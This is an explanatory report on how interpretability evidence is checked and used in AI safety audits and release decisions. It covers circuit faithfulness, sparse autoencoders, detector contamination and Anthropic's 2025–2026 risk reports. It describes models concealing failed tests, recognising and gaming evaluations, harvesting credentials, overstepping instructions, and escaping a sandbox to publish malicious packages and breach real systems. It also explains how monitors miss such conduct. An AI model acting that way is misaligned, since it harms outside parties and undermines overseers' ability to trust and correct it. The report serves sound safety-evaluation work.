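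But some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose each method catches 95 percent of easy faults and 20 percent of hard ones, and two-thirds of faults are easy. Each method still catches 70 percent overall. But 64 percent of the hard faults (0.8 × 0.8) will be missed by both methods, and so will about 21 percent of all faults, more than twice as many as the independent calculation suggests. A first test that finds nothing lowers the probability of a fault to about 1.7 percent, and a second lowers it only to about 1.4 percent. Almost all the remaining faults will be hard ones, which are probably the ones the reviewer fears most.

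The cybersecurity incidents are a real example of the same text misleading two separate checks, human readers and automated monitors. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic's staff largely took this at face value and reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic later found that its new offline monitors for sabotage and recklessness would also have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

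Checks that relied on other evidence did better. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably in later tests, and the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still attacked, which suggested that its stated belief did not drive its actions. Interpretability provided weak evidence for the same conclusion, indicating that in some cases the model's statements might have been inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state.

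The strongest reason to use interpretability in an audit is that it may fail in different cases than behavioural tests do. But if researchers examine activations only from the conversations in an ordinary audit, they will miss faults that those conversations never trigger, just as someone reading the transcripts would. Two probes trained on the same examples of lying may also miss the same lies.

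A trial on models with planted faults should report which faults each method found, as well as how many. Suppose behavioural tests find 42 of 60 planted faults and white-box methods find 30. If the behavioural tests also found 28 of those 30, the white-box methods add only two, and the combined detection rate rises from 70 to 73 percent. If the behavioural tests found only 16 of them, the white-box methods add 14, and the combined rate rises to 93 percent. The white-box methods find 30 faults in both cases, but in the second they find 14 of the 18 that the behavioural tests missed.

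## Checking for explanations that are wrong or incomplete

Trials on planted faults show how often a method succeeds, but a reviewer must also judge the particular explanation a developer offers. Suppose the coding agent's developer has studied the agent's false test report and says it has found and disabled a small circuit that made the agent conceal the failed tests. That explanation could be wrong, or it could cover only part of the mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. The reviewer's main job is to check how well the developer tested its explanation.

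### Faithfulness: whether the circuit works alone

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. To test a circuit for this, researchers disable everything outside it and see whether what remains still behaves like the full model. They often measure the result with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them to probabilities. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The faithfulness of a circuit is the percentage of this preference that it reproduces:

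100 × (*C*ₘ − *C*ⱼ) / (*M*ₘ − *M*ⱼ)

Here *C* is a logit from the circuit alone, *M* is a logit from the full model, and the subscripts stand for Mary and John. If the logit for "Mary" is higher than the logit for "John" by 4 in the full model and by 3.6 in the circuit, the circuit is 90% faithful.

An unfaithful circuit scores far from 100% in either direction. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scored 7%, probably because it lacked many of the features involved, and another that scored 348%. A score well above 100% can mean that the circuit leaves out components that normally suppress the answer.

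The score also depends on how researchers disable the other components. They can set the activations to zero, replace them with an average, or copy them from a different prompt. Zeroing removes everything, whereas the other two methods keep whatever the prompts have in common, such as basic grammar. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure, and that small changes in procedure could alter a circuit's score considerably. A reviewer should ask for scores from more than one procedure and distrust a circuit that does well on only one.

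Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example of how this choice can mislead. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the answers barely changed, because the neurons produced nearly the same signal every time. The model relied on that signal, but there was no evidence that the signal contained information about any particular city.

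The developer of the coding agent could make the same mistake. If zeroing the supposed concealment neurons stops the false reports, the developer should also try replacing their activations with ones recorded in sessions where the agent reported honestly. If only zeroing stops the false reports, the neurons may do something the agent needs for many tasks.

### Completeness: whether the behaviour survives without the circuit

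A complete explanation includes everything that matters to the behaviour. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), an early test disabled random parts of the circuit, both in the circuit alone and in the full model, and checked that the two still behaved alike. There are usually too many combinations of parts to test, so *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) and several other studies instead remove the whole circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

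A circuit can be faithful without being complete. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts written like simple children's stories. On their own, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the probability that the model gave to the next word. Removing the circuit reduced that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some prompts, the circuit could produce the word on its own, but the model still produced it without the circuit because it had other routes.

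This difference is crucial if a developer claims to have removed a fault. A high faithfulness score shows that the circuit *can* produce the false report, but the developer needs to show that nothing else can. If nothing else can, removing the circuit should stop the agent from concealing failures, including on tasks that weren't used to find the circuit. Even if the agent passes this test, it might have a backup route that becomes active only in other situations. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes completeness as hard to test, partly because researchers have no reliable list of the components a circuit should include.

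The full network is a perfectly faithful and complete explanation of itself, so a good explanation must also be small. Researchers often check whether every component is needed by removing one at a time, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how this check can fail. In its example, a network should output the value B, and a proposed circuit combines B and two copies of A using XOR ("exclusive or"). XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the two copies of A cancel out and the circuit gives the right answer. Removing any single component breaks the circuit, which makes all three look necessary. But removing both copies of A leaves B, which is already the right answer.

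### Different explanations that pass the same tests

More than one circuit may pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable.

They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the researchers to search for explanations exhaustively, and they did so in two ways:

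- Starting from the network, they listed its possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical steps that matched each neuron's activity, and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.
- Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for places in the network that behaved like each step, including when they intervened on it. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

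Most of these explanations were incompatible with each other. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks.

These are toy networks, and real language models may differ. Méloux and colleagues accept this but think someone would have to show why the problem disappears. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

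Yavuz has since found a similar problem in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions. To reach the answer Scar, for example, a model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character into the two-step question, which made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, the 12 neurons included two separate subsets, either of which was enough on its own to change the preference. Such alternatives seemed more common when the model was less confident of its answer, though Yavuz noticed this only after looking at some of the results.

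Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could judge an explanation by whether it helps them predict or control the model.

A third option is to adopt stricter criteria. In the XOR experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in causal abstraction, a theory that would require an explanation to account for everything it leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) responds that causal abstraction is necessary but not sufficient, and that its all-or-nothing standard is hard to apply to the partial explanations researchers usually have.

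The practical reply is convincing when a developer wants an alarm, since any circuit that reliably predicts concealment will do. It is less convincing when the developer wants to clear a model for release, because two explanations can fit every test and still predict different behaviour in a new situation. For example, the agent might have made the false report because it tries to finish quickly, or because it conceals failures when it expects nobody to check. A reviewer can ask the developer to name the best rival explanation, find a case where the two predict different behaviour, and test the model on it. If the developer has never looked for a rival, its explanation may be just the first one that fitted.

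### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Many explanations start from a list of features, so they leave out anything missing from that list. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds a model's activations exactly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the part it fails to rebuild.

The researchers found that a linear formula, applied to the original activations, could predict about half of this error and more than 90% of the variation in its size. The predictable part probably includes concepts that the dictionary has not learned yet, and a larger dictionary might learn some of them. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the models' middle layers when dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries may never remove it. When the researchers ran the model on the rebuilt activations, both parts of the error made its text predictions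 worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

Autoencoders may miss less when they are trained on a single subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on medical text had a smaller reconstruction error than general-purpose ones, and that less of this error was linearly predictable.

A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the dictionary contains the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered fewer than a tenth of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the features that were active most often. This is a serious weakness for a safety review, because a feature for a catastrophic plan should almost never be active.

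The developer can check whether the missing part matters in a given case by replacing the agent's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and rerunning the task. If the agent now reports that the tests failed, the features on the list cannot fully explain why it concealed the failures.

### Dictionaries that change between training runs

The list of features also depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, while smaller dictionaries for a smaller model shared 42%. The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew. The features differ because training can settle on many different solutions that are each hard to improve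 with small changes. Among nine autoencoders trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single training run probably misses some that a person could have understood.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report partly reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model, and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable ones had little effect on the model's predictions, and their labels more often described surface details such as fragments of words. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of the activations in every run, though each autoencoder divided that region differently.

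Instability is therefore less worrying for the features that contribute most to predicting ordinary text. But Gerasimov and colleagues measured effects on that task, and their unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. A feature for sabotage would also be rarely active and would contribute little to predicting ordinary text, so it could be important despite a small average effect.

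If a developer says it searched a dictionary and found no feature for concealment, the reviewer should ask it to repeat the search with several dictionaries trained from different starting values. The readings should also stay the same when the developer rephrases the input. Ladner and Althoff (2026) found in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning could change many of the most active features in five families of models. Some of this instability came from the models themselves, because rewording also changed some of GPT-2's predictions.

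### Baselines that a claim should beat

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a clear label shows that a feature reflects something the model has learned. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers to erase anything learned, and trained autoencoders on the resulting networks. Another language model then wrote a label for each feature and tried to use that label to pick out the words that activated the feature.

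In many settings, the labels for the random networks worked about as well as those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already made up of recognisable parts, and that a random network may preserve this structure. A clear label may therefore describe a pattern in the text that the model never learned to use. The random and trained networks still differed in a way that the scores did not measure. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, whereas those from the trained networks became more varied in later layers, which suggests that they represented more abstract ideas.

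Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to the autoencoder. They kept some of its parts at or near random values and trained the rest. On a trained language model, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with individual features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that normal autoencoders have found the model's own concepts, though the results don't prove that they learn nothing useful.

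Different claims need different baselines:

| Claim | Baseline it should beat | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| This feature is something the model learned | Features from the same network with random weights | The label may describe only the text |
| This dictionary contains the model's concepts | An autoencoder with parts fixed at random values | The score does not depend on what the dictionary learned |
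| These neurons produce the behaviour | The same number of random neurons, and the same neurons with activations from other prompts | Any similar damage would have the same effect, or the neurons do a more general job |
| This direction controls the behaviour | Equally strong pushes in random directions | Any large disturbance would change the output |
| This probe detects lying | A probe trained on random labels, and simply asking the model whether it lied | The probe has memorised its examples, or is unnecessary |
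| Internal evidence improves the audit | The same auditor using only transcripts | The internal evidence adds nothing in this case |

A developer should choose its baselines before it sees the results. Otherwise it can try several and report only the ones its method beats.

### When a detector influences training

A detector that passes all these checks can still become unreliable evidence if the developer uses its readings to train the model, a problem called contamination. Suppose the developer penalises the agent whenever a probe detects concealment. The agent can avoid the penalty by no longer concealing failures, or by concealing them in a way that the probe does not detect. Training rewards both changes equally, so if the probe later detects nothing, the developer cannot tell from that result whether the agent has stopped concealing failures.

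Contamination can also happen without a direct penalty, if a developer retrains a model until an alarm stops. Suppose each retraining has a 10% chance of removing the fault, and the detector misses 10% of faulty versions but never gives a false alarm. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of producing a sound model and a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of producing a faulty one that the detector misses. Because each retraining creates another chance for the detector to miss a fault, a developer who stops at the first version that doesn't trigger the alarm will end up with a faulty model about 47% of the time (0.09 / 0.19).

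A reviewer should therefore ask for a record of every decision that each detector influenced, including choices between training runs or datasets. The developer should also reserve at least one detector for the final assessment, ideally one that uses different data and a different method. If the detector used in training stops finding the fault while the reserved detector or behavioural tests still find it, the model has probably learned to evade the training detector. If the developer then retrains the model until the reserved detector stops finding the fault too, that detector is no longer an independent check.

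Developers have good reason to use internal signals in training, because this might remove faults they could not otherwise find. But they cannot then use the same signals as independent evidence that the training worked.

### Proofs based on a mechanistic explanation

All these checks cover a limited number of cases. A proof could cover every possible input, and understanding how a network works might make such a proof practical to compute. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 very small networks built like language models, each with about 8,300 parameters. Each network received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest.

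The researchers found that the networks paid much more attention to larger numbers and then copied the number they attended to. They used this explanation to prove that each network was right on at least a certain share of all 16.8 million possible inputs. The more of the explanation a proof used, the less computing it needed, but the weaker its guarantee became:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
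|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% (the true accuracy) |
| Split the network into its three main paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Each unexplained part may have a small effect, and in practice these effects may largely cancel out. But unless the researchers can explain why they cancel, the proof must assume they all add up in the most harmful way. For some of the shorter proofs, this reduced the guaranteed accuracy almost to zero.

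Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations tended to give stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations. If a network is right 99.9% of the time but a proof based on its explanation guarantees only 35% accuracy, the explanation is probably missing something, or the proof is not making good use of it.

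Researchers have since extended the approach, but not to a complete large model. They had to write early proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. On a model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful guarantees for individual layers of one type, but the errors were too large to give one for the whole model.

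Other researchers have tried to prove that the explanation itself is faithful. Hadad and colleagues developed a way to find circuits that provably match the full image-recognition network for every input within a small range. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching after tiny changes to the input. Ladner and Althoff calculated guaranteed limits on how far autoencoders and transcoders could depart from the layers they describe in GPT-2 and other small language models. The gap grew in later layers, until they doubted that the features could still be interpreted meaningfully. Retraining one autoencoder reduced its guaranteed limit by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that rewording the input would not push them out of the top 20. They also had to examine each layer separately because their tools could not yet handle a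 whole model.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what is being proved. If a model is supposed to return the largest of four numbers, the correct output is easy to define for every input. To prove that a coding agent never conceals a failed test, researchers would first have to define concealment precisely enough for a computer to check.

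## How the evidence has been used in release decisions

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model will never conceal a failed test, so developers base release decisions on weaker evidence. Anthropic has published a great deal about what it looked for inside its models, what it found and how far it relied on the findings. These findings have often changed how the company interpreted its tests, but it has not publicly said that it withheld a model because of something it found in the model's activations.

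### Tests that the 2025 models recognised

By late 2025, Claude models recognised some of Anthropic's tests so often that the company stopped trusting the results. One set of tests used three families of exotic scenarios to see whether a model would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), the model gave many clear signs of recognising all three scenarios as tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. Because the tests were all variants of the same three stories, Anthropic expected that Haiku 4.5 also recognised them when it didn't say so. The company chose not to report the full results because it did not trust them to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency.

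Discarding a test that the model recognises avoids false reassurance, but it leaves the reviewer with less evidence about extreme situations. The model might have behaved well even if it hadn't recognised the test. To check, researchers can suppress the activation patterns that represent being tested and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, recognising the test probably made it look better than it is, unless the suppression damaged something else. By early 2026, Anthropic was doing this for most of the evaluations it relied on.

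### A practice run on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It completed the main draft of its sabotage report on the model on August 20 and published the report in October (Anthropic, 2025), too late to influence the original release. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the report as practice for the affirmative case that Anthropic's policy would require at a threshold no model had yet reached.

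They concluded that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe. They were moderately confident that it had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. They didn't think these two points were enough, so they also examined the most plausible routes to harm one at a time.

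The exercise affected later models more than it affected Claude Opus 4. Anthropic substantially revised its threat models as a result, and changed its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The exercise also drew the team's attention to an interpretability method they had not been prioritising.

### Claude Opus 4.6: internal evidence in a supporting role

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic described experiments with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The company's sabotage report on the model came out shortly after the launch and too explained a decision already made, although it drew on a pre-release assessment.

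Anthropic made three claims to rule out dangerous goals that the model would pursue across many situations. It said that the model's training was relatively unlikely to produce such goals, that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of them, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. Anthropic did not consider any one of these claims sufficient.

Internal evidence contributed to each claim. For the claim about training, Anthropic cited the good record of earlier models and said it was "further reassured" by a limited amount of white-box work on them. The alignment assessment included an open-ended investigation by the interpretability researchers, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. Anthropic trusted this investigation mainly to catch goals that were active in many contexts.

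To check whether the model was hiding problems during tests, Anthropic used steering vectors, derived from several sources, to suppress features that might lead the model to believe it was being tested. It ran most of its important evaluations both with and without this suppression. It also made the tests more realistic, for example by giving the model the real instructions and tools of Claude Code, the company's coding product. Anthropic concluded that the model's awareness of tests had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on its willingness to help with misuse. It didn't think this awareness was hiding important problems, partly because it had also observed the model in real pilot use.

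Anthropic acknowledged that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive conclusion by studying them alone. It compared this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in a person. It instead looked for agreement between different kinds of evidence, including what the model was able to do.

In one capability test, researchers told the model to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to do only its main task. It succeeded 18 percent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. A plan that required five successes in a row would work about once in 5,000 tries, if the attempts were independent. The result is much less reassuring about harm that needs only one success, such as planting a single backdoor, although Anthropic argued that such an action would have to be more complex.

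Anthropic then considered eight routes to catastrophe. It rated the model's lack of propensity as a strong protection against three of them and a moderate one against the other five. It rated monitoring separately, and never above moderate. So its conclusion that the risk was very low depended heavily on judgements about what the model was inclined to do. Interpretability was one source for those judgements but had no rating of its own, so a reader cannot tell how much the conclusion would have changed without it.

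### Signs of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Researchers had more to explain with interpretability in Claude Mythos Preview, because they had already caught the model misbehaving. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the model on April 7, with an update on the model's alignment risk. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the card, describes several incidents. The model searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials, and obtained some for messaging and source-control services. In one case it edited a running program to change where that program sent data. When a user asked it to stop one evaluation, it took down all evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

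Anthropic examined these episodes with sparse autoencoder features and activation verbalizers. It found that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active, though the model did not mention either in its written reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have known what the model did but might have taken it for clumsiness.

The finding is stronger than a feature activation in an ordinary conversation, because the researchers had independent evidence of the misbehaviour and studied it with two methods. But it still depends on the feature labels. Getting round an access restriction is closely related to concealment, so a feature could respond to the task itself as well as to an intention to deceive. To tell these apart, researchers would have to suppress the features and see whether the model became more open about what it was doing.

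The card also extended the work on evaluation awareness. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic searched the model's activations for unstated awareness of being tested, then studied whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour. Because Anthropic uses Claude models to grade many of its tests, it also checked whether they favour their own work. *Section 4b*, another summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview's bias towards transcripts attributed to Claude was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

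In its risk update, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but acknowledged that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing. The company did not believe that the model's willingness to break rules to finish difficult tasks significantly raised the risk of serious harm. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

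That rating combined judgements of how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Signs of concealment are relevant to both, since a model that hides its reasons is also harder to monitor. Anthropic gave less weight than before to the good record of its earlier models, because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than previous releases. It also reported errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considered these tolerable at this level of capability, but thought the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

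Anthropic made the model available only to selected customers. This restriction let the company leave harm from outside use out of its risk assessment and consider six routes to catastrophe instead of eight. The internal findings made the account of the model's behaviour more worrying, but Anthropic still used the model heavily inside the company, where it considers the risk of sabotage greatest.

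### Claude Mythos 5: the right fault at the wrong severity

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This helps a reviewer because a model that doesn't know it is breaking a rule may need clearer instructions, while one that knows and continues has a problem with its priorities.

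Anthropic also found that the model often thought about being tested or graded without saying so. Digital Applied (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that in training on coding tasks with a high risk of the model gaming the grader, the model was aware of being graded in about 24 percent of episodes but almost never mentioned it. In 6 percent of episodes, the awareness was actively exploitative. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but did not affect the code.

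None of this raised the official risk rating. The card's executive summary originally rated the alignment risk "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the company changed the rating to "low" for a different reason.

### The August 2026 argument, claim by claim

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers its models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. It contains the company's most formal argument about misalignment. Under its definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, an individual computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. This includes scheming that never appears in the model's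 text. According to the definition, understanding a computation this fully might require interpretability tools that do not exist yet. Anthropic has to estimate the danger mostly from outside the model.

The argument divides the risk into three kinds. *Known* misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear across a wide range of inputs, and *context-dependent* if it needs conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

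risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

This is true by definition, so the argument depends on the estimates that go into it. Anthropic supports them with eight claims:

1. **The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.** They do badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at well-chosen moments.
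2. **Expected harm from known misalignment is low.** The models break rules in order to complete tasks, but Anthropic has seen no sign of broader harmful goals behind this.
3. **Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.** The support comes from earlier models, attempts to create misaligned models on purpose, the training process and the alignment assessment.
4. **Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low.** The evidence resembles that for claim 3 but is weaker, because a test may never create the triggering conditions. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe.
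5. **Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.** A model would need many attempts, some would fall under monitoring, and Anthropic would detect at least one and respond.
6. **Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.** Anthropic is less confident here and relies more on claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely in the first place.
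7. **The eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic studied are representative enough.** For each, it argues that the harm is unlikely or that it would catch the problem in time.
8. **The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.** A capable backdoor would be hard to insert without detection, and few people with the means to do it would want a catastrophe.

Most of the other claims depend on claim 1, because Anthropic often relies on having looked for a kind of misalignment and not found it, which is good evidence only if the model could not have hidden it. As an illustration, if claim 1 is true, unknown pervasive misalignment might have a 0.1 percent chance of existing, and safeguards might fail to prevent 30 percent of the harm. If claim 1 is false, the absence of warning signs means less and the safeguards are easier to evade, so the figures might be 2 percent and 80 percent,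 making the risk about 53 times as high. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 did, and lists being wrong about covert capabilities among its concerns.

Interpretability supports the argument mainly in two places. It forms part of the alignment assessment behind claim 3, and it helps with claim 1 because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests of those capabilities and deliberately do badly. Anthropic can use natural language autoencoders to look for signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so. But these tools produce many unsupported statements, so they offer only modest reassurance, and claim 1 still rests mostly on the models' poor performance.

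Claim 5 depends on monitors that read what models write and do, and its weak points are easier to measure. An automated system flags suspicious work, and a second stage filters out false alarms before researchers review about 50 cases a week. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but on two of the test sets it also discards most of the real cases. Missing those cases may be acceptable if a misaligned model has to act many times to cause harm, but it is a serious weakness if one action is enough or if the filter always discards the same type of case.

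### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic thought its arguments, taken at face value, probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. On July 30, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic therefore raised the rating because of what models had done, not because of a finding in their activations.

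Neither rating has a strict numerical definition, so although readers can tell that Anthropic became more worried, they cannot tell how much more or what evidence would produce a "medium" rating. Mowshowitz also points out that claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", which makes it hard to see how the total could have been "very low".

The new rating did not lead to a general slowdown. Anthropic decided to keep Model 2 for internal use and, as a precaution, first deployed it only in parts of the company with better controls. The review before that deployment was much shorter than a normal one and consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Most of its evidence came from earlier versions of the model, so even a thorough study of activations might have described a slightly different network from the one Anthropic deployed.

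Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.1 with the higher rating. It explained in the system card that "low rather than very low" reflected its increased uncertainty after the incidents.

### What the incidents revealed about earlier assessments

In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the four cybersecurity incidents, which offer a rare chance to compare what pre-release assessments found with what the models later did.

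The oldest of the four incidents dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. In its February sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had argued that if earlier models had been coherently pursuing harmful goals, it would probably have seen warning signs. The January incident doesn't refute this, because Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had goals beyond its assigned task. But it shows that a model could attack outsiders without Anthropic noticing for seven months, which makes an absence of warning signs less reassuring.

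The pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5 had identified the right kind of fault. The June system card described reckless actions and internal signs that the model knew they were transgressive. But the incident was far more serious than the examples Anthropic had seen. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's systems, and it was told that it had no internet access. It reached the real internet anyway, spent hundreds of steps trying to register an account, and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's live database.

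The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation, and the investigators mainly wanted to know whether it believed this. It might have known or suspected that the claim was false, or it might have convinced itself that the claim was true because believing it let the model continue. The first explanation would be worse for oversight, because every monitor that reads the model's reasoning depends on that reasoning being roughly honest.

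Anthropic tried to distinguish the two using interpretability. It used the natural language autoencoder and a tool it calls the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a particular word. The table gives the main results, including some for an internal research model that attacked third parties in another of the incidents.

| Text examined | Internal sign | How often it appeared |
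|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's statements that its environment was simulated | Words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" in the template lens | 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text |
| Actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated | An autoencoder description indicating that the environment was real | 44 of 234 (19%) |
| Mythos 5's later answers that its actions were harmless | Repeated descriptions of the answer as a rationalisation | 103 of 2,430 (4%) |
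| The research model's answers that it would not attack real targets, after which it carried on | The same | 10 of 210 (5%) |

The signs all point in the same direction, and for the second row Anthropic excluded passages where the nearby text raised the possibility that the environment was real. But the signs are weak, and the third row has a benign explanation. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task, so "building a justification for continuing" could simply describe the text.

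For the research model, Anthropic looked for the same signs in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such answers there were. The model carried on in 210 of the 225 answers in which it had said it would not attack real targets. If the comparison used only the other 15, there would be about a 48 percent chance of finding no signs even if they were equally common in both groups. Anthropic called the white-box results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own.

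Experiments on the model's behaviour were more informative. In one, the researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package and added evidence that the internet connection was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45 percent of runs, as before. It abandoned that route completely only when a message stated that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The experiment showed, without interpreting the model's activations, that its stated belief had little influence on its actions.

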